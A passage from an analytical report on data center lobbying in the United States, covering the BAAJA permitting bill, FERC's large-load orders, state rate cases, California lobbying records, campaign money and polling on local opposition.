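They may also pay less than the law first suggested. On 3 December, the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), from a blog that opposes the bill, quotes a Bloomberg report that the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or similar services. It also quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice, which warned that the wording might extend to cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT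 but called the effect uncertain.

The House was due to consider S. 5848 in the week of 7 December, under a rule that requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Johnson doesn't identify any company that asked for the exemption. Lobbying reports for the fourth quarter, due in January 2027, should show who lobbied on it, but probably not who proposed the wording.

### The Protect American AI Act

Michael Baumgartner, a first-term Republican from eastern Washington, introduced the Protect American AI Act in the first half of 2026. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes a bill that would have let data centers and other "covered infrastructure" go ahead without proper environmental review. It would also have made lawsuits over a faulty review much harder:

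- Opponents would have had 90 days to challenge a project's permits.
- Only certain courts could have heard the cases.
- Judges would have had fewer remedies to order, so a developer could have lost in court and perhaps kept building.

The 90-day limit matters because developers often use shell companies and nondisclosure agreements, so neighbors might not learn who is building, or what, until much of that time has passed.

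The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, which seldom handles environmental law, with a markup two days away. Earthjustice wrote a letter opposing it and, within 24 hours, gathered signatures from environmental, consumer, civil justice and AI transparency groups, and from local groups in Washington state. The article gives the number of signers as "over 100" in one place and "more than 130" in another. A few hours after Earthjustice delivered the letter, the committee pulled the bill.

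The short interval makes this look like a clearer case of influence than the steel amendment. But Earthjustice organized the campaign, and its article gives no explanation from the committee. Earthjustice also reports that Pramila Jayapal and other Democrats were ready to speak against the bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had written on social media that he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law," according to POLITICO reporting cited by Earthjustice. If other Republicans privately agreed with Massie, the committee's leaders might have pulled the bill even without the letter, though the letter could also have helped create those doubts.

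Independent evidence confirms only part of this account. Defenders of Wildlife also disclosed lobbying on the bill, but its report doesn't show why the committee pulled the bill from the markup. The committee can still schedule it again.

Later in the year, environmental groups faced BAAJA, a much broader attempt to limit reviews and lawsuits. The bill restricts judicial review of energy and infrastructure projects and changes the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind most federal environmental reviews. It could make a gas plant or pipeline that serves a data center harder to challenge, though it doesn't include Baumgartner's exemption. The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation opposed it. Oregon Senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden held up the final Senate vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, according to MPR News' *Senate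 approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The groups had weeks to organize this time instead of a day, but clean energy developers and the oil and gas industry both supported the bill, and 15 Senate Democrats voted for it.

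## Lobbying at regulators, in the states and in elections

Federal regulators were already considering who should pay for data centers' grid connections when Congress passed BAAJA. On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the interstate grid, and asked for a decision by the end of April 2026. FERC regulates how power plants connect, but had historically left states and utilities to handle customers' connections.

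Wright's proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks the public questions before an agency drafts a rule. It covered customers above 20 megawatts. According to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, by the law firm White & Case, Wright wanted each customer to pay for all the grid upgrades it needed. Grid planners would also study new customers and new power plants together. On its page for the case, FERC adds that customers willing to cut their power use when the grid is strained might get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days.

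Anyone can comment in a FERC docket by typing a short note online or uploading documents. About 175 companies, associations, state agencies and others submitted more than 3,500 pages of comments.

None of those pages has to appear in a lobbying report, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not treat written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts. A private call to a FERC commissioner about the same proposal can count as one. Cama found that more than 20 companies or groups named executive branch action in their lobbying reports for spring 2026, and several times as many organizations commented in this one docket.

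### What the commenters asked for

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sorted the comments by issue in *What’s at Stake in FERC’s Large Load Proposal?* Commenters disagreed about the 20-megawatt threshold. Supporters liked that it matched FERC's existing procedure for power plants. Critics thought it would cover midsized factories that states already handled, and many preferred a threshold between 50 and 100 megawatts.

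Commenters also disagreed about who should pay for upgrades. Making each customer pay for its own follows the same principle as charging the data center for its substation. But a new transmission line can make the grid more reliable for everyone, which is an argument for sharing the cost. Steelmakers added that a technology company might be able to afford a huge connection bill that a steel mill could not. State commissions, utilities and technology firms proposed a compromise in which the customer would pay first and get some of the money back if the upgrade helped others.

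A harder technical question is how to plan for a data center that brings its own power plant. Suppose a site needs 200 megawatts and has generators that produce 150. Developers wanted planners to study it as a customer that takes 50 megawatts from the grid, which makes the connection cheaper and faster. Utilities and grid operators wanted them to plan for the full 200, to protect other customers if the generators failed on a hot afternoon when the grid had little to spare.

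Some developers wanted a faster grid connection in return for promising to reduce their data centers' electricity demand. State commissions, consumer advocates and utilities replied that most large data centers still run around the clock and have shown little willingness to cut back. Some technology companies, including Meta, acknowledged this.

The most important dispute was over FERC's authority. According to CSIS, developers and technology companies favored a stronger federal role, while states and many utilities opposed it. In its reply comments, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state regulators, counted 19 state commissions that had filed comments, all of which worried that FERC would or could intrude on their control of retail rates.

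The technology companies were more cautious than the think tank's summary suggests. Meta warned FERC against a "one-size-fits-all regulatory solution nationwide" and preferred guidance and best practices, with minimum standards where appropriate. The Data Center Coalition asked for "a measured approach that recognizes the historic balance of federal and state roles." The companies need permits, tax breaks and retail contracts from the states, so they had good reason not to join a federal challenge to state powers. A lawsuit over jurisdiction could also have delayed their projects.

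NARUC quoted these commenters to try to show FERC that many others shared its doubts, but some were poor examples. The data center company Equinix wrote that it took no view on which government should have authority, and the coalition did not rule out FERC using its powers. The power producer Talen Energy is a better example, because it predicted lawsuits between FERC and the states and called the proceeding the wrong forum for quick action.

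Consumer advocates also disagreed about the proposal. The national association of state consumer advocates rejected the claim that it would leave state authority unchanged. The offices that represent households in Pennsylvania and Delaware, which filed as the Joint Consumer Advocates, supported federal regulation of the transmission and wholesale side of large-load connections, provided states kept their existing powers.

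### Why a docket reveals more than a lobbying report

Some of the same organizations described their interest in data centers both to Congress's record keepers and to FERC:

| Organization | Federal lobbying report | Comments to FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute | "Data center issues generally" | FERC can make useful reforms "without wading into the most sensitive jurisdictional issues" |
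| Exelon | "Resource adequacy, reliability, and data center load growth matters" | Data center demand at its subsidiary ComEd has grown 27 percent a year, and ComEd expects 11,000 megawatts of extra demand by 2040 |
| Data Center Coalition | Grid connections, among other subjects | FERC should respect the historic division between federal and state roles |

The difference comes from what each document is for. An LD-2 report satisfies the law if it identifies the subject. A company submits a comment to persuade commissioners, who will also read opposing comments, so it has to state its position and give reasons. Anybody who disagrees can answer those reasons in the same file.

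FERC's use of the comments is also partly traceable. In its later order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC lists every commenter in an appendix and says it relies on the comments throughout. It cites Exelon's growth figures, for example, as evidence that PJM faces unusual demand. No equivalent record exists for the amendment that exempted steel mills from the Ratepayer Protection Act.

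A citation doesn't prove that a comment changed anyone's mind, because FERC may have cited Exelon in support of a view it already held. Dockets also contain no spending figures, and comments are public, so companies may leave out their less attractive reasons.

### What FERC did with the proposal

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, instead of writing the national rule. These "orders to show cause" required each operator and the companies that own its power lines to defend their current terms for serving large loads or explain how they would change them.

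| Issue | Energy Department's proposal | FERC's June orders |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Above 20 megawatts | New sites of 50 megawatts or more, connected at more than 69 kilovolts |
| Where | The whole country | The regions of six grid operators |
| FERC's authority | Extends to how large customers connect to the interstate grid | Covers transmission service and its costs; FERC claims no new power over connections |
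| Cost of grid upgrades | The customer pays 100 percent | A minimum payment, backed by a financial guarantee |

FERC wrote in its announcement that the orders "advance" the Energy Secretary's directives. But *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, and the table supports this. States kept their authority over connections, and critics of the low threshold got a threshold within the range they had asked for.

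The manufacturers did worse at FERC than in Congress. FERC's definition covers any large enough new commercial or industrial customer, not just computing facilities, so a new steel mill can fall under the orders even though the House exempted it from the Ratepayer Protection Act.

Technology companies had mixed results. As developers had wanted, FERC told the operators to create new services for customers that can reduce their demand, including temporary service while grid upgrades are under construction. But FERC also decided that letting large customers subtract their own generation from their demand to lower their transmission charges appeared unreasonable, and it directed the operators to set a limit on the practice. A 200-megawatt site with 150 megawatts of its own generation could therefore pay far more than the charge for the 50 megawatts it draws from the grid.

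The cost rules protect households less than they may appear to, because the customer under FERC's rules is usually the utility that buys transmission service for the data center. Suppose a transmission owner spends $40 million on a line for a data center that never opens. Under the kind of agreement FERC described, the local utility that requested the service would have promised a minimum payment, which would better protect customers of neighboring utilities. The local utility might then try to recover that payment from its own households. Whether it could would depend on the state commission and the utility's contract with the data center.

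FERC acknowledged that states have to prevent this second kind of cost shifting. Chairman Laura Swett said "free riding" by data centers was not an option, but White & Case points out that the orders leave the main tools for stopping it with the states. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its power over transmission "if our hand is forced."

Splitting one proceeding into six also made it harder for small groups to take part. A large utility can hire lawyers for several dockets, but a small consumer group may have trouble following even one. FERC told everyone who wanted a role in the PJM case to apply to intervene there, even if they had already commented on the national proposal.

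### Where the FERC cases stand

The grid operators originally had 60 days to respond. FERC extended the deadlines to November, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). All six operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November.

Meanwhile, FERC had considered a separate PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new power plants. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported on 12 October that FERC thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and seemed discriminatory. FERC was evidently willing to protect state powers in a particular case as well as in general statements.

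PJM's new proposal would combine the studies of large customers and power plants into a single review lasting one year, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Gayed gives more detail on the proposals:

- PJM would require customers that take its faster services to reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.
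- MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000. Customers would owe the cost of their upgrades even if they never built their sites.
- The Southwest Power Pool would limit the upgrade costs shared across its region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

The Southwest Power Pool's limit would be a flat $25 million for any site that meets FERC's definition of a large load, because $500,000 per megawatt reaches $25 million at 50 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt campus would therefore get no more shared money than a 50-megawatt one.

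The newsletter is a weak source for anything beyond these terms because it uses the filings to recommend shares in a gas turbine maker. It calls the proposals a "rulebook" that the operators have already written, but FERC has not approved them.

John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy a lot of electricity, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's plan would slow down both new power plants and customer connections. Gayed describes the same plan as about twice as fast as the current process. Both could be right if the combined review is quicker in principle but a problem with one project delays the others.

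MISO has faced objections to another proposal, a fast track for large customers that bring their own generation. Critics complained that it lacked protections for ratepayers and favored utilities that own both power plants and wires over independent power producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*).

At the start of December 2026, FERC had six proposals left to decide and had not issued a national rule. It had kept the original docket open, so it could still act in regions without such a grid operator.

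### Two rate cases in Ohio and Indiana

State commissions set most of the terms on which utilities serve individual data centers. A utility proposes a tariff, which is a schedule of prices and conditions for a class of customers. Consumer offices, companies and advocacy groups can then join the case, submit testimony and negotiate. Organizations often get their preferred wording into binding rules this way, and their participation does not appear in federal lobbying records.

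In a case that Hendrix describes, the utility AEP Ohio proposed separate terms for data centers, with the support of consumer groups. Amazon, Google and the Data Center Coalition opposed the proposal, but the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted it in 2025. The terms put more of the upfront cost on data centers.

Bill Michael, a lawyer for the state's consumer advocate, said the central questions in the case were who should pay for the infrastructure and who should bear the risk "if it didn't pan out," which is a question about stranded costs.

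The coalition said it was "very disappointed," and its president, Josh Levi, predicted regulatory uncertainty and harm to Ohio's economy. The coalition has been fairly consistent in preferring rules that apply to every large customer. It criticized the Ohio tariff, which singled out data centers, and later supported the original Ratepayer Protection Act, which covered large customers in every industry.

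The industry soon won a different fight in Ohio, where Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a budget provision that would have stopped the state from granting new sales tax exemptions to data center developers. The coalition had lobbied to keep the exemptions. Zach Schiller of the research institute Policy Matters Ohio told Hendrix that companies such as Amazon already had exemptions lasting decades, so the veto mainly helped later arrivals. That benefit may have been brief, because by August 2026 *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, listed Ohio among the states that had frozen data center tax incentives.

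The Indiana case ended in a settlement on the terms for connecting data centers. Indiana Michigan Power signed it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition, the state's consumer counselor and the advocacy group Citizens Action Coalition. Regulators approved it in 2025.

Citizens Action Coalition signed even though it had called in 2024 for Indiana to halt construction of the largest data centers. A group can therefore oppose more construction and still negotiate its terms.

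Ben Inskeep, who works for the group, told Hendrix that the companies had far greater resources. Google and Amazon each filed testimony, and the Data Center Coalition brought experts. Inskeep also learned from the talks that the industry's interests were "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing." A federal count of clients can show that Amazon and the coalition both lobbied, but not when they wanted different things.

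### California's lobbying register

California requires organizations that lobby the state to report their spending every quarter. Like the federal form, the state report does not break spending down by bill. The news organization CalMatters analyzed the reports for the first half of 2026 in *The data center backlash is here* (2026).

In 2025, California lawmakers tried to pass four bills to regulate data centers. After lobbying by the industry, all four died or became much weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one, which would have made data centers disclose their water use, and expressed concern about holding back AI. The only one to become law required little more than a state study of the effects of data centers' electricity demand.

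Lawmakers came back in 2026 with seven bills:

| Bills | What they would do |
|---|---|
| SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383 | Shift the cost of electric infrastructure from households toward data centers |
| AB 1577, AB 2469 and AB 2619 | Require disclosures or estimates of water use, and in some cases other resources |
| SB 887 | Require environmental review of every data center project, with a faster process for sites that meet water and energy standards |

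The Data Center Coalition opposed nearly all of the bills. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, called the coalition, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Chamber of Commerce the bills' strongest opponents. Filings did not show Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI lobbying California lawmakers directly on data centers. Their trade groups did so instead, so a search of the register for the companies' names would have missed this lobbying.

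CalMatters reports that utilities, technology companies and their representatives spent millions of dollars on lobbying, with data center bills "a primary focus." The individual figures suggest that most of the money went to other subjects:

| Organization | Lobbying in California, first half of 2026 | What is known about the data center share |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $2.86 million from April to June alone | Less than 5 percent, according to the company |
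| Amazon | More than $500,000 | Several of 33 bills |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | More than $100,000 | Unknown, but it lobbied on several of the data center bills |
| Anthropic | Nearly $90,000 | Unknown; the company says it took no position on specific bills |
| Data Center Coalition | About $60,000 | Probably almost all |

PG&E estimates that it spent less than $143,000 on data center lobbying in the quarter. Outsiders can't check that figure, and the company has an interest in keeping it low. If the estimate is roughly right, data centers account for very little of PG&E's lobbying that quarter, its second-highest since 1999. Even so, a few percent of PG&E's budget could exceed everything the coalition spent in Sacramento in six months.

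The evidence that spending rose in 2026 is also mixed. The coalition had its second- and third-highest quarters of spending ever, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group was on course to spend more than in any year since at least 2005. But Amazon spent $500,000 in six months, a slower pace than in 2025, when it spent more than $1.7 million over the year. Anthropic's spending was also slightly below its 2025 pace of more than $200,000 a year. Both companies could have caught up in August, when the session's last bills came to a vote.

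Adding the state figures to the federal ones could count some money twice, because PG&E's federal total for the second quarter may include some of the state spending, depending on the company's accounting method.

AB 1577 and AB 2469 passed the legislature on 27 August. The legislature had until 31 August to pass the other five bills, and Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto whatever passed. The two votes were encouraging for the sponsors, but the legislature had also passed the water bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. Diane Papan, a Democrat who wrote two of the 2026 bills, thought the politics had changed because some cities were now threatening to ban data centers. Companies that had fought off disclosure rules a year earlier could now see them as milder than a ban.

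### New York and the other states

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites built for cloud computing and AI. The moratorium stops new projects whatever their developers offer to pay, so it goes much further than most of California's bills, which would let construction continue and change what companies pay or report.

California's lobbying reports show each organization's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but they are not enough to conclude that lobbying worked there and failed in New York. A fair comparison would also need New York's lobbying reports and the earlier drafts of its measure. Companies may have lobbied just as hard in New York and lost, or they may have obtained exemptions that made the final version less burdensome.

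Other states acted against the industry's wishes. Texas halted new data center connections until an audit of its grid operator is complete, according to McGuireWoods. Pennsylvania required data centers to fund their own energy infrastructure and get local governments' consent before the state would issue permits. Florida, New Jersey, Oklahoma and Tennessee passed laws to protect ratepayers.

McGuireWoods advises data center developers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks they face. In its alert, the firm recommends joining the legislative process early and running a public affairs campaign to "test and shape public opinion." It expects other states to copy the laws in Florida, Oklahoma and Tennessee, which would make amendments in the first states to legislate far more influential than later ones.

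That may help explain why the industry is forming new organizations to work outside Washington. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank are behind the American Infrastructure Alliance, which became public in October 2026 and is focusing on the states. It is separate from the AI Infrastructure Coalition that Kyrsten Sinema co-chairs. Each of the 50 states has its own lobbying disclosure rules, and federal reports need not include any lobbying the alliance does in state capitols.

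### Advertising, campaign money and votes

The Data Center Coalition was already campaigning among the public in Virginia in 2024. It set up a nonprofit, Virginia Connects, whose backers also include chambers of commerce and real estate developers. While state lawmakers were considering bills that could have hurt the industry, the group sent residents text messages and leaflets about the benefits of data centers.

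The group also made videos, and Hendrix found that one had 5.7 million views and another 4.2 million, although the group's account had fewer than 200 subscribers. A public affairs agency in Richmond had paid to promote the videos, so the view counts mostly reflect how much advertising the group bought and don't measure how many Virginians watched to the end or changed their minds.

Levi said Virginia Connects would not support candidates. The coalition does that through a separate political action committee, which can give money directly to campaigns. It gave $50,000 to leadership committees linked to Don Scott, the Democratic speaker of Virginia's House of Delegates, and smaller amounts to 34 state lawmakers. The coalition spends far more on federal lobbying, but state campaigns cost less than federal ones, and Virginia has more at stake in this industry than any other state.

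Neither the advertisements nor the donations would appear on an LD-2 report as lobbying on data centers. Someone who relied on the federal record would therefore miss an organized attempt to influence the same state lawmakers through lobbyists, their voters and their campaign funds.

These sums are a better guide to data center politics than the much broader total of AI campaign money. An AI company may support a candidate because of safety rules, copyright or state AI laws, even if it also needs more data centers. Its donation counts as data center money only if the group that received it campaigned on data centers. The Data Center Coalition's gifts are easier to classify because the coalition represents a single industry.

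The clearest election result on data centers comes from Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, where 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban in 2026, McGuireWoods reports. The ballot question was only about data centers, so the result is strong evidence of what those voters wanted. But a city with a proposed project nearby may be much more hostile to data centers than average, so the result is a poor guide to national opinion.

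The November midterms can't isolate the issue in the same way, although data centers had become a major subject for candidates by the summer. People who vote for a candidate with a plan for electricity bills may care more about taxes or health care. A candidate could also win with the industry's money after promising to make data centers pay more, in which case the industry would have backed the winner but lost on the policy.

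## What set off the increase

At least 102 more groups reported lobbying on data centers in spring 2026 than a year earlier, and Cama offers three reasons. Officials began to act, which drew in groups their proposals would affect. The industry grew, giving many more businesses a stake in it. Public opposition also made the subject too dangerous to ignore. These reasons overlap, and new wording in the filings accounts for some of the increase, but each would have brought in different groups at different times.

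### Government action

Lobbying on a question that no official is considering usually wastes money. Once a bill or a proposed rule appears, its opponents have as much reason to lobby as its supporters. If government action caused the increase, new groups should have started lobbying on both sides soon after an official step, and some should have little to do with data centers. The steelmakers fit this pattern well. They don't build data centers, but they objected within days to a House bill that would have covered steel mills.

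In *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (2005), Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the idea on more than 45,000 of the first reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, from 1996 to 2000, sorted by the 74 issue codes of the time. For 56 of those codes, they could also count congressional hearings on the same subject. For smaller sets, they had federal spending and the number of firms in the matching part of the economy, so they could compare the effect of government attention with that of an industry's size.

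They then estimated how many additional lobbying reports went with each additional hearing in the same year:

| What the estimate takes into account | Reports by organizations with their own lobbyists | Reports by hired lobbying firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings only | 1.67 | 2.90 |
| Hearings, spending, number of firms and earlier lobbying | 0.25 | 1.96 |

The second row is the fairer test, because the number of reports in one period predicts most of the number in the next. Hearings still had an effect, mainly on the use of hired lobbying firms, which a client can take on much faster than it can open a Washington office. The effect on organizations' own reports was significant only at the 10 percent level. Federal spending had a small effect, and the number of firms had no statistically significant effect.

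That last result is only weak evidence against industry growth as an explanation. The second row is based on 21 issue areas in two years, and Leech and colleagues acknowledge that the number of firms hardly changes in so short a time. The data center industry, by contrast, grew enormously within a few years.

Organizations can be slow to notice that a policy affects them and to decide to lobby, so the researchers also tested the effect of hearings from the previous ten years. They still found an effect, though it was far smaller per hearing. Lobbyists can also cause hearings, but that objection is a little weaker for this test because the hearings came before the lobbying.

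The effect found in the study seems too small to explain the increase in 2026. By the second row, ten more hearings would lead to about 22 more reports, far too few to account for 102 new groups. However, hearings are a narrow measure of what the government did about data centers, since they leave out FERC's proposals, the White House pledge and the bills.

A follow-up study, *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), again found that hearings affected lobbying more than spending did, and that much lobbying responds to regulations rather than budgets. Most federal proposals on data centers are about who pays for the grid and who may connect to it, so they are the kind of measure that should attract lobbyists.

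### The count of state bills

Government attention grew fastest in the states. The Center on Global Energy Policy counted more than 190 state bills on data centers in 2025, about nine times as many as in 2024, which implies about 21 that year. It searched a legislative database for terms including "data center" and "large load" and removed bills on other subjects. It also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for bills the search had missed, and checked the links they gave. A little of the increase is due to the legislative calendar, because Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

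The pace picked up again in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that a tracking project counted more than 300 state bills in the first six weeks of the year. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports more than 60 in Virginia alone by April. Lawmakers file many of their bills at the start of a session, so the six-week figure can't be used to estimate a yearly total, and it may rest on a different definition of a data center bill than the earlier count of 190 in eleven months. Even so, the difference between the two counts is large enough to show that the pace increased.

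The content of the bills also changed. Roughly 50 of the 2025 bills offered data centers tax breaks or other benefits, more than 40 dealt with electricity rates, and about 40 would have required disclosure. By early 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. Many state governments were therefore considering data center bills while still wanting more data centers, so public opposition can't be the whole reason they acted.

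In *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists*, Tobias and Zuckerman (2026) found from state records that when Ohio's legislature took up data centers, clients hired hundreds of lobbyists to influence the bills.

### Industry growth

As the data center industry grows, it affects more businesses, regardless of what Congress does. If that growth was the main cause of the increase, the number of groups lobbying should have risen steadily as projects reached more suppliers, landowners, builders and utilities.

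Economic evidence strongly suggests that competition with data centers contributed to the increase. Axios reports that data centers added more than $21 billion to private construction spending in a year when the rest of the sector shrank by more than $100 billion. In Northern Virginia, Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million to build about 500 homes. Companies that previously had no interest in data centers now compete with them for land, transformers and electricians.

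The industry is also moving into rural areas. Hatfield's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) puts the number of data centers operating in February 2026 at more than 3,000, with at least 1,500 more in development. Axios puts the number operating at about 4,000. Of the existing data centers, 87 percent are in urban areas. Most of the planned ones are in rural areas, particularly in the South and Midwest, according to Radde's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026).

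Electric cooperatives, which are among Elizabeth Whitney's clients, serve much of that countryside, so the move alone would bring many of them into the debate. Matthew Leggett, an energy lobbyist at K&L Gates, similarly told Cama that the construction was raising questions in regions where they hadn't come up before.

The industry's growth best explains the early part of the increase. Public Citizen found that the number of data center lobbyists rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2025. Congress was not yet considering any of the main 2026 bills during that period. Suppliers such as Ecolab and Siemens were also lobbying on data centers by late 2025.

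Growth is a weaker explanation for what happened next, because the bill, rather than growth, gave a steelmaker a particular reason to write to a House committee in June 2026.

### Public opposition

The Sierra Club's Patrick Drupp told Cama that members of Congress were "actually reacting to pressure from their constituents." On this account, companies lobby because angry voters threaten their projects, and environmental groups lobby because members of Congress are now willing to listen. If so, lobbying should increase after voter opposition does.

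Poll results on data centers depend heavily on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of adults opposed a local data center in March 2026, 48 percent strongly, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Gallup (2026) asked about "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI and offered no neutral answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49 percent opposition, much lower than Gallup's figure for almost the same weeks. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, opposition was about 70 percent in Annenberg's spring survey and 72 percent in Gallup's, so the two polls agree quite well.

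Other polls vary for similar reasons. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults nearly the same question as Gallup and found 65 percent opposed. In August 2026, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* reported only 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in support, though data centers ranked last among ten kinds of local development.

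Polls that repeat a question are much more useful for measuring change than a single poll. The news site Heatmap has asked people four times, in the same words, about a data center near their homes. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that the latest sample was 2,045 registered voters, who answered online after receiving a text message. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* covers the May round.

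POLITICO asked people about data centers within three miles of their homes (*Poll*, 2026). Pew's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August with one of 8,512 in January.

| Question | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap: oppose one near home | 42% in August 2025, 51% in February 2026 | 71% in May 2026, 75% in August |
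| Annenberg: oppose new ones in the area | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in June and July |
| POLITICO: oppose one within three miles | 28% in January 2026 | 50% in October |
| Pew: mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% in January 2026 | 50% in July and August |
| Pew: mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% in January 2026 | 49% in July and August |

All five rose within months, which is unusually fast for public opinion. The rise was also specific to data centers. Annenberg found that views of AI in general did not change between its two surveys, and that heavy AI users were about as opposed to a local data center as people who never used AI.

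### Opposition to one project and opposition to all

People who oppose a data center near their home may not want to stop data centers everywhere, and a national lobbying campaign responds to national policy. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July 2026 and found that 29 percent thought the costs outweighed the benefits and communities should limit construction. Another 42 percent saw benefits but wanted disclosure of energy use and stronger rules to protect residents. The 42 percent may be somewhat inflated, because ARI is an advocacy group that favors AI regulation and the option these voters chose was an attractive middle position.

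Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) suggests that few opponents object only to their own local project. In the February survey, 52 percent would not support data centers near any residential area, and another 8 percent objected only to one in their own community. Climate Power, which the Sierra Club helped found, advises campaigns on climate politics, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line*. The question also covered residential areas in general, so respondents who opposed data centers there could still accept one in an industrial zone.

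Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, published in July 2026, found that most voters opposed having a giant data center nearby but didn't want Congress involved.

Most of the bills in Congress were about electricity rates, but opponents of data centers had a wider range of complaints. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, such as water and energy. Only about one in five mentioned economic harm, a category that includes higher utility bills. Public anger may have pushed Congress to act, but the cost disputes among utilities, data centers and other large customers better explain why most of the bills were about rates.

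### Blocked and delayed projects

Local opposition was costing developers money before the national polls turned. Data Center Watch reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025. According to Tran, Data Center Watch had counted 20 such projects worth $98 billion for April to June 2025, the quarter POLITICO used as its baseline.

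The AI security company 10a Labs runs Data Center Watch and sells the project-level data behind these totals. The free summary doesn't define a delay or explain how the researchers decide that local opposition caused it, even though projects also stall over power supply, financing and equipment. A project that loses a month to a second hearing may count the same as one that is blocked. Axios's figures of 75 projects and $130 billion repeat the same estimate, so they don't confirm it.

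The number of projects nearly quadrupled between the two quarters, but their total value rose by only a third, probably because a few enormous projects dominated the earlier figure. According to the summary, early 2026 roughly equaled all of 2025. In dollars, that would leave only about $32 billion for the other nine months of 2025, so the comparison makes more sense for the number of projects.

Even with these doubts, the tracker is useful evidence about timing. Developers had a reason to seek help from politicians in spring 2025. But most of the decisions they were losing were local ones, such as county zoning, which federal lobbyists can do little to change.

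### The order of events

The table lists the main dates alongside the lobbying record. It has no column for industry growth, because construction continued throughout and the spending figures are annual.

| Quarter | Government action | Public opposition | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | States consider a wave of new bills | 20 projects blocked or delayed | Fewer than 100 groups; Data Center Coalition spends $125,000 |
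| July to September 2025 | Trump orders faster permits | Heatmap finds 42% opposed | Coalition spends $360,000 |
| October to December 2025 | Energy Secretary Wright sends FERC a proposal | Democrats win two utility commission seats in Georgia | Coalition spends more than $500,000, perhaps with double counting |
| January to March 2026 | More than 300 state bills; GRID Act, moratorium bill and White House pledge | Heatmap finds 51% opposed; 75 projects blocked or delayed | Coalition spends $420,000 |
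| April to June 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Act; FERC's orders to grid operators | Heatmap finds 71% opposed | More than 200 groups |

The coalition's spending almost tripled in the summer of 2025, according to OpenSecrets, while Heatmap's survey respondents were still evenly split, so national opinion can't have caused the increase. Possible causes include local fights, the industry's growth, and Trump's order on permits, which gave the coalition a policy to defend and extend.

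The first federal proposals also came before the sharpest turn in the polls. Wright wrote to FERC in October 2025, and the GRID Act was before the Senate in February 2026, when Heatmap found a bare majority opposed. In January, POLITICO's respondents still slightly favored candidates who supported data center construction, but by October they were more likely to oppose them. Politicians did have earlier warnings, above all in Georgia, where Tran reports that Democrats campaigned largely on utility costs and won by more than 25 points.

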